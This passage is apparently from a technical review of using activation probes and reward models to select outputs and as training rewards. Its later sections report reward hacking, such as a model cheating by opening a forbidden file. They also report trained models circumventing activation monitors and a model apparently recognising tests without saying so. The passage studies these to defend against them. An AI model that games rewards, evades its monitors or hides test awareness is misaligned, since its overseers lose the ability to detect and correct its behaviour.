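HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected quality changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem as stated is too general. If the right outputs were those between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the score, plus the top 0.1%, best-of-N would be right 50% of the time at N = 9, 9% at N = 80 and 99% at N = 5,000, so accuracy would rise, fall and rise again. The conclusion holds if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. Since that is hard to know in advance, it is safer to measure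 accuracy over a wide range of N.

A system can choose less greedily instead of limiting N. Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ·score), where λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high λ it becomes ordinary best-of-N. If three candidates are at the 20th, 60th and 100th percentiles and λ is 2, their chances of being picked are 12%, 27% and 61%. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on a score they had reversed for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 candidates upwards, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N.

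Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can get worse once N is too large, and designed a method whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows. It penalises large departures from the model's original distribution. Wachi and colleagues use a related rule that multiplies each candidate's original probability by

weight = max(0, (score − c) / β)

The constant c makes the weights average 1, and a larger β spreads selection more evenly across the candidates. For four equally likely candidates with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and β = 2, c is 0 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. The top candidate is then selected with probability 62.5% rather than with certainty.

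Softer selection limits the damage from an unreliable score but gives up some of the benefit of a reliable one. With the reward model for which larger N made responses safer, Wachi and colleagues' softer rule chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise each candidate by how unusual it is. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network usually predicts poorly when a response is unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the response's score. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.2-3B's chosen answers that are correct, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

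| Test set | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K, yet the penalty helped on all three sets. On the other two, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the reward model was making the selection worse there. The absolute scores on those two sets are low for a model that does so well on GSM8K, and wrongly formatted answers may explain some of the failures.

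An error probe already reads activations, so a system could add the same kind of penalty with little extra work. But the penalty cannot detect a wrong answer that looks typical. Yu and colleagues also tested it with reward models rather than error probes.

### Checks that the score cannot influence

The most direct test is to plot true accuracy against the number of samples, N, alongside the accuracy of a random choice, a majority vote and a perfect selector. Plotting the probe's score doesn't show whether accuracy improves, because the score always rises with N. The test should extend to the largest N the system will use, since a rare error may not appear among fewer samples. If the same plot is used to choose N, the final accuracy should be measured on new questions.

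A system can return a wrong answer because no candidate was right, or because a wrong candidate outscored a right one. Wachi and colleagues' analysis suggests also counting these failures separately. More candidates reduce the first kind, but in their experiment the second kind became more common as N grew and accounted for the overall rise in unsafe choices. Separate counts can show that the ranking is getting worse even while total accuracy is still improving.

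A second probe not used for selection is a cheaper check than new labels, but it is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the normal example with 16 candidates, suppose the second probe's score also has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If the two probes' errors are independent, the second probe's average score rises by 0.44, which is the rise implied by the gain in quality. If the probes share many errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, it rises by 1.41 for the same gain in quality. Two probes trained on the same activations and labels are likely to share errors, so the second should use different training data and, ideally, a different source of information.

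Some studies of guidance check their results with a model that wasn't used for the guidance. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) guides text with one reward model and checks the results with a separate 72-billion-parameter judge. *Spectral Evolution Search* evaluates images with reward models other than the one it optimised. A separate judge can still share a weakness with the optimised score, such as a bias towards a certain format.

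Labels collected after the intervention avoid this problem. They need to cover the answers the system actually returned, since a probe's accuracy on ordinary outputs may not carry over to selected ones. Calibration on these answers is more informative than AUROC, because selection narrows the range of scores, which lowers the AUROC even if the probe works as well as before. If the probe predicts that 5% of the returned answers are wrong, but 60 of 200 labelled answers are, then the observed error rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and the probe greatly underestimates the error rate among the answers it selects.

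## Training on the probe's score and the risk of gaming

Sampling, guidance and steering leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also use a probe's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several outputs, gets a score for each and becomes more likely to write outputs like those that scored well. The benefit remains after training, even without the probe. But the model can learn to score well on the probe without being right.

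Training can favor high-scoring outputs much more strongly than best-of-N, which makes an output at most N times as likely. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the best of four samples exactly, and the developer repeats this for five rounds. An output that the probe overrates can then become up to 1,024 (4⁵) times as likely in ordinary use, without any further selection.

Training also changes the model's activations. The probe learned to detect errors from the original model's activations, so if the same false sentence later produces different ones, its error score may fall even though the sentence is still false. If a developer uses one probe as both reward and monitor, the reward can stop improving accuracy, and the monitor can miss the errors that would reveal this.

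### Teaching a model to revise its claims

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests this kind of training on factual errors. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on the long factual prompts that Obeso and colleagues assembled for their token-level probes. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a localisation probe marks each piece of text that makes a checkable claim.
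2. A classification probe reads the activations across that text and estimates the chance that the claim is false.
3. If the estimate passes a threshold, which was 0.7 in the tests, the system asks the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write the revision.
4. One reward probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. Each estimates the chance that the revision properly resolves the false claim.
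5. The system multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which the original model provides. Reinforcement learning then uses the result as the reward.

Retractions and corrections need separate probes because a good retraction only has to identify the false claim and express uncertainty, while a good correction must also supply a true replacement. Since retracting is easier, the researchers adjusted the reward during training to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

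In one example that the researchers selected, the model first wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles. It revised this to seven titles, all won as a player.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, supplied the training labels by extracting the claims from Gemma's answers, checking them with web search and grading the revisions. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, and the two reward probes each had 0.88. The reward probes therefore make mistakes that training could exploit. In one case, a failed correction received a score of 0.785.

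The main attraction of the probes is their low cost. Using them to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. The lower figure excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The full system sampled 32 revisions of each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. On 999 held-out prompts, it reduced false claims by 58% compared with the original model. The table breaks down this reduction.

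| Source of the reduction | Share of the original false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Revisions placed in the answer improve what the model writes next | 35% |
| Revisions resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13% |
| False claims remaining | 42% |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10%. The largest part of the improvement depends on inserting each revision into the answer before the model continues. This prevents later claims from building on the error and may make the model more careful in general.

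Much of that effect needs no training. The web version of *Features as Rewards* reports that the original model, with the same monitoring and its own revisions inserted, achieved a 24.9% reduction from context alone. The original model's total reduction was about 31%, so training and the choice among 32 revisions together added about 27 percentage points.

A model can also reduce false claims by making fewer claims. Without inserted revisions, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the 10% reduction has another cause. With inserted revisions, the average fell 7% to 59.1. The missing claims account for about 7 of the 35 points from context if they would have been false as often as the others, and for more if the model mainly left out claims that were more likely to be false.

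The monitoring probes flagged only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of every 100 false claims, the system corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20 and left another 24 flagged but unresolved. About 85% of the flags were right, so for every 100 false claims, the probes also flagged about 10 true ones.

These figures suggest that the revisions introduce some errors. After the first two effects in the table, 55 of every 100 original false claims remain. Resolving 32% of those would remove about 18, but the revisions account for a reduction of only 13 in the table. The difference could come from new false statements in the revisions or from true claims that the revisions made false.

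### Choosing among 256 revisions

The researchers also tested the reward probes without training the model. They sampled up to 256 revisions of each false claim from the original Gemma. The system took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct the claim, then kept the highest-scoring revision of the winning type. The success rate kept rising up to 256 revisions, so over-optimisation had not yet outweighed the benefit of having more revisions to choose from.

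For comparison, Gemma rated the same revisions on a scale from 1 to 10. Choosing by these ratings improved the results only slightly as the number of candidates grew. With 256 candidates, the probes' success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher.

The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations rank the revisions well but that the model cannot express this ranking when asked. The comparison does not establish this, because the probes were trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma rated the revisions without such training. A ten-point scale also probably produces many ties among 256 candidates. A text classifier trained on the same grades would show how much of the probes' advantage requires activations.

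### Separating the reward from the monitor

The main safeguard in *Features as Rewards* is to compute the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the revision that the model in training has written, and the probe reads the copy's activations:

reward score = g(h₀(text)), not g(h_θ(text))

Here g is the reward probe, h₀ gives the original model's activations and h_θ gives those of the model in training. Because h₀ never changes, the same text always gets the same score. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations alone.

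*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard to train a model that writes practice tasks. It also finds that an accurate, well-calibrated probe can be a poor reward. If the probe gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, the model has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore measure how much the reward varies across the model's outputs before they start training. An error probe that only detects whether a question is hard would have this problem when training compares several answers to the same question, because they would all get similar scores.

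As its second safeguard, *Features as Rewards* keeps the monitoring probes out of the reward. The localisation and classification probes select the claims the model should revise, but training never rewards the model for changing their scores. The separation is incomplete. All four probes learned from the same model's activations and the same grader, so they may share errors.

To test whether training had damaged the reward probes, the researchers ran them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. Choosing among 32 revisions gave almost the same rates of successful corrections and retractions either way. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked revisions usefully, although it comes from a single training run. The result also means a running system needs to hold only the trained model in memory.

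A frozen copy cannot stop the model from learning to write text that the probe overrates. Gemini's grades also improved, which is the evidence against this kind of gaming. The share of false claims that the model successfully revised rose during training, mostly in the first 300 of the 360 steps, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising at the end.

The researchers also looked for side effects. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so their general quality seems unchanged. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by one point or less, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The researchers treat this as similar performance, but a two-point drop across MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions is unlikely to be chance, and it matters because MMLU tests knowledge.

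Some of the other benchmarks were weak checks. The researchers measured the original model's score on MATH as 23.3%, compared with a published 83.8%. Their set-up evidently missed most of the model's mathematical ability, so it could also have missed a loss of that ability.

The largest weakness is that Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. Suppose the original model writes 100 corrections, of which 60 are right, 30 are clearly wrong and 10 are wrong but accepted by Gemini. The measured success rate is 70%. If training turns 20 of the clearly wrong corrections into wrong ones that Gemini accepts, the measured rate rises to 90%, while the true rate stays at 60%. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which makes an error this large less likely, but only an independent grader could measure the remaining bias.

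The experiment also covers only one model and one training length. *Features as Rewards* acknowledges that more training might make gaming the probe easier than learning the intended behaviour, and its web version calls the result "only a first data point".

### Whether the original monitor survives

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, tested the frozen copy more directly. The researchers trained two models to avoid harmful answers, using probe scores computed from activations. In one condition, the score came from a frozen copy of the model and was used only as a reward for the text. In another, training went through the probe, adjusting the weights directly to improve the score of the model's own activations.

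They then took the probe that had detected harmful answers before training and applied it, unchanged, to the trained models. Harm scores run from 0 to 1. The Llama model is a version altered to stop it refusing requests.

| Model and training | Harm score | Safe requests answered | AUROC of the original monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B, trained through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
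| Mistral-7B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

Both methods made the models much less harmful, but training through the probe left the original monitor weak for Mistral and close to chance for Llama. Someone watching only the models' behaviour would not have noticed this. Using the frozen copy preserved the monitor but led to more refusals of safe requests.

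The gap between the two conditions comes mainly from how the score enters training, although they also used different kinds of probe. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe as an ordinary reward, without training through it, the original monitor kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Each setting had only one training run.

The changed models' activations still contained the information after the original probe failed. A new linear probe trained on those activations again had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. A developer can therefore restore monitoring by training a new probe on fresh labels, but first has to notice that the old one has failed.

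Fel and colleagues found the same pattern with a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalising the internal signal of cheating almost eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after training through the probe, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 with the other methods.

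Even with the frozen copy, when Fel and colleagues trained the models on harmful requests for much longer, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. Both received low harm scores, so the models were still rewarded after their answers had stopped being useful. In the factual setting, a model might similarly retract everything or write corrections too vague to be wrong. Checking the monitor would not reveal this, so a developer also has to keep grading the text.

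*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that the training method matters, using a model with one billion parameters. The probe still detected toxic text after the researchers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, but it became less reliable when they added its score as a penalty while training the model on examples. Using several probes instead of one helped only marginally.

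In other experiments, models trained against monitors that read their activations have learned to evade those monitors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports some of these experiments.

One of the tasks Wong and colleagues studied resembles Goodfire's. Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies, and the reward rose with the number of facts as well as with their accuracy and the quality of the text, so the model could increase its reward by inventing facts. The best set-up that used a probe, which read the activations of the model being trained, reduced hallucination by 9%. The best set-up that used a separate language model as a judge reduced it by 86%.

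The biography task was harder for a probe than Goodfire's task in *Features as Rewards*, because part of the biography reward favoured the errors that the probe had to prevent. Nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured false claims, so Goodfire's success may not extend to training in which accuracy conflicts with another goal, such as detail or persuasiveness.

Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward. In a coding task, they simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that started out equally or more accurate. Unlike random mistakes, a real probe's mistakes usually have a pattern that training can reinforce.

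### Evasion, drift and deception

A monitor can work worse after training even if the model has not learned to game it. In learned evasion, training on the monitor's score teaches the model to score well while continuing the unwanted behaviour. In accidental drift, the activations change because the model is learning something else, and the monitor no longer fits them. Neither is enough for deliberate deception, which requires the model to distinguish the true answer from the false one and give the false one in order to mislead.

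When a probe catches fewer hallucinations, the cause can be hard to identify. On the biography task, the probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was being trained. The model may have learned to avoid detection, or it may have begun to invent facts of a kind absent from the probe's training data.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a likely example of drift. The researchers trained models with a reward for answers that a program can check. A probe from before training separated questions the model could derive the answer to from those it could not, with positive scores meaning "derivable". After ten of the training runs, the probe still ranked the questions well, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But the underivable questions now averaged between +2 and +13, so the original cut-off of zero would classify many of them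 as derivable. The derivable questions averaged +22 to +27, so raising the cut-off would correct most of these errors without a new probe.

Repeating the training without the probe's score can show whether the monitor deteriorated because of evasion or drift. If it deteriorates just as much, using the score in the reward was not the cause. In the experiment on harmful answers, the original monitor kept its AUROC of 0.87 when Fel and colleagues left out the penalty for harm, so drift from the rest of the training cannot explain the fall to 0.64 and 0.52.

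This comparison identifies the effect of training on the score, but it cannot show that the model intends to deceive. Fel and colleagues call the effect "circumvention" and avoid the common term "obfuscation", which suggests a wish to conceal. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss, and this can make the probe's scores misleading without the model planning it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why a failing probe is also only weak evidence that a model is hiding the truth. Researchers often train truth probes on prompts that ask for honest answers. In those prompts, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the probe could be detecting either property. When the instructions call for a lie on a yes-or-no question, the two answers are opposites. A probe that detects the expected answer with an AUROC of 0.9 then has an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth.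 Because the training data never taught the probe to tell truth from instructions, the low score alone doesn't show that the model has learned to conceal what it knows.

### Monitors in production at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already uses monitors based on internal activity in production. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tools that translate activations into text as the basis for these monitors, and reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors mainly concern misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, so their use does not show that probes for factual errors are ready for the same role.

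Lindsey argues that such monitoring is becoming more urgent because a model's output and written reasoning may reveal less than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases where Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not write this down. Training does not directly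 reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods.
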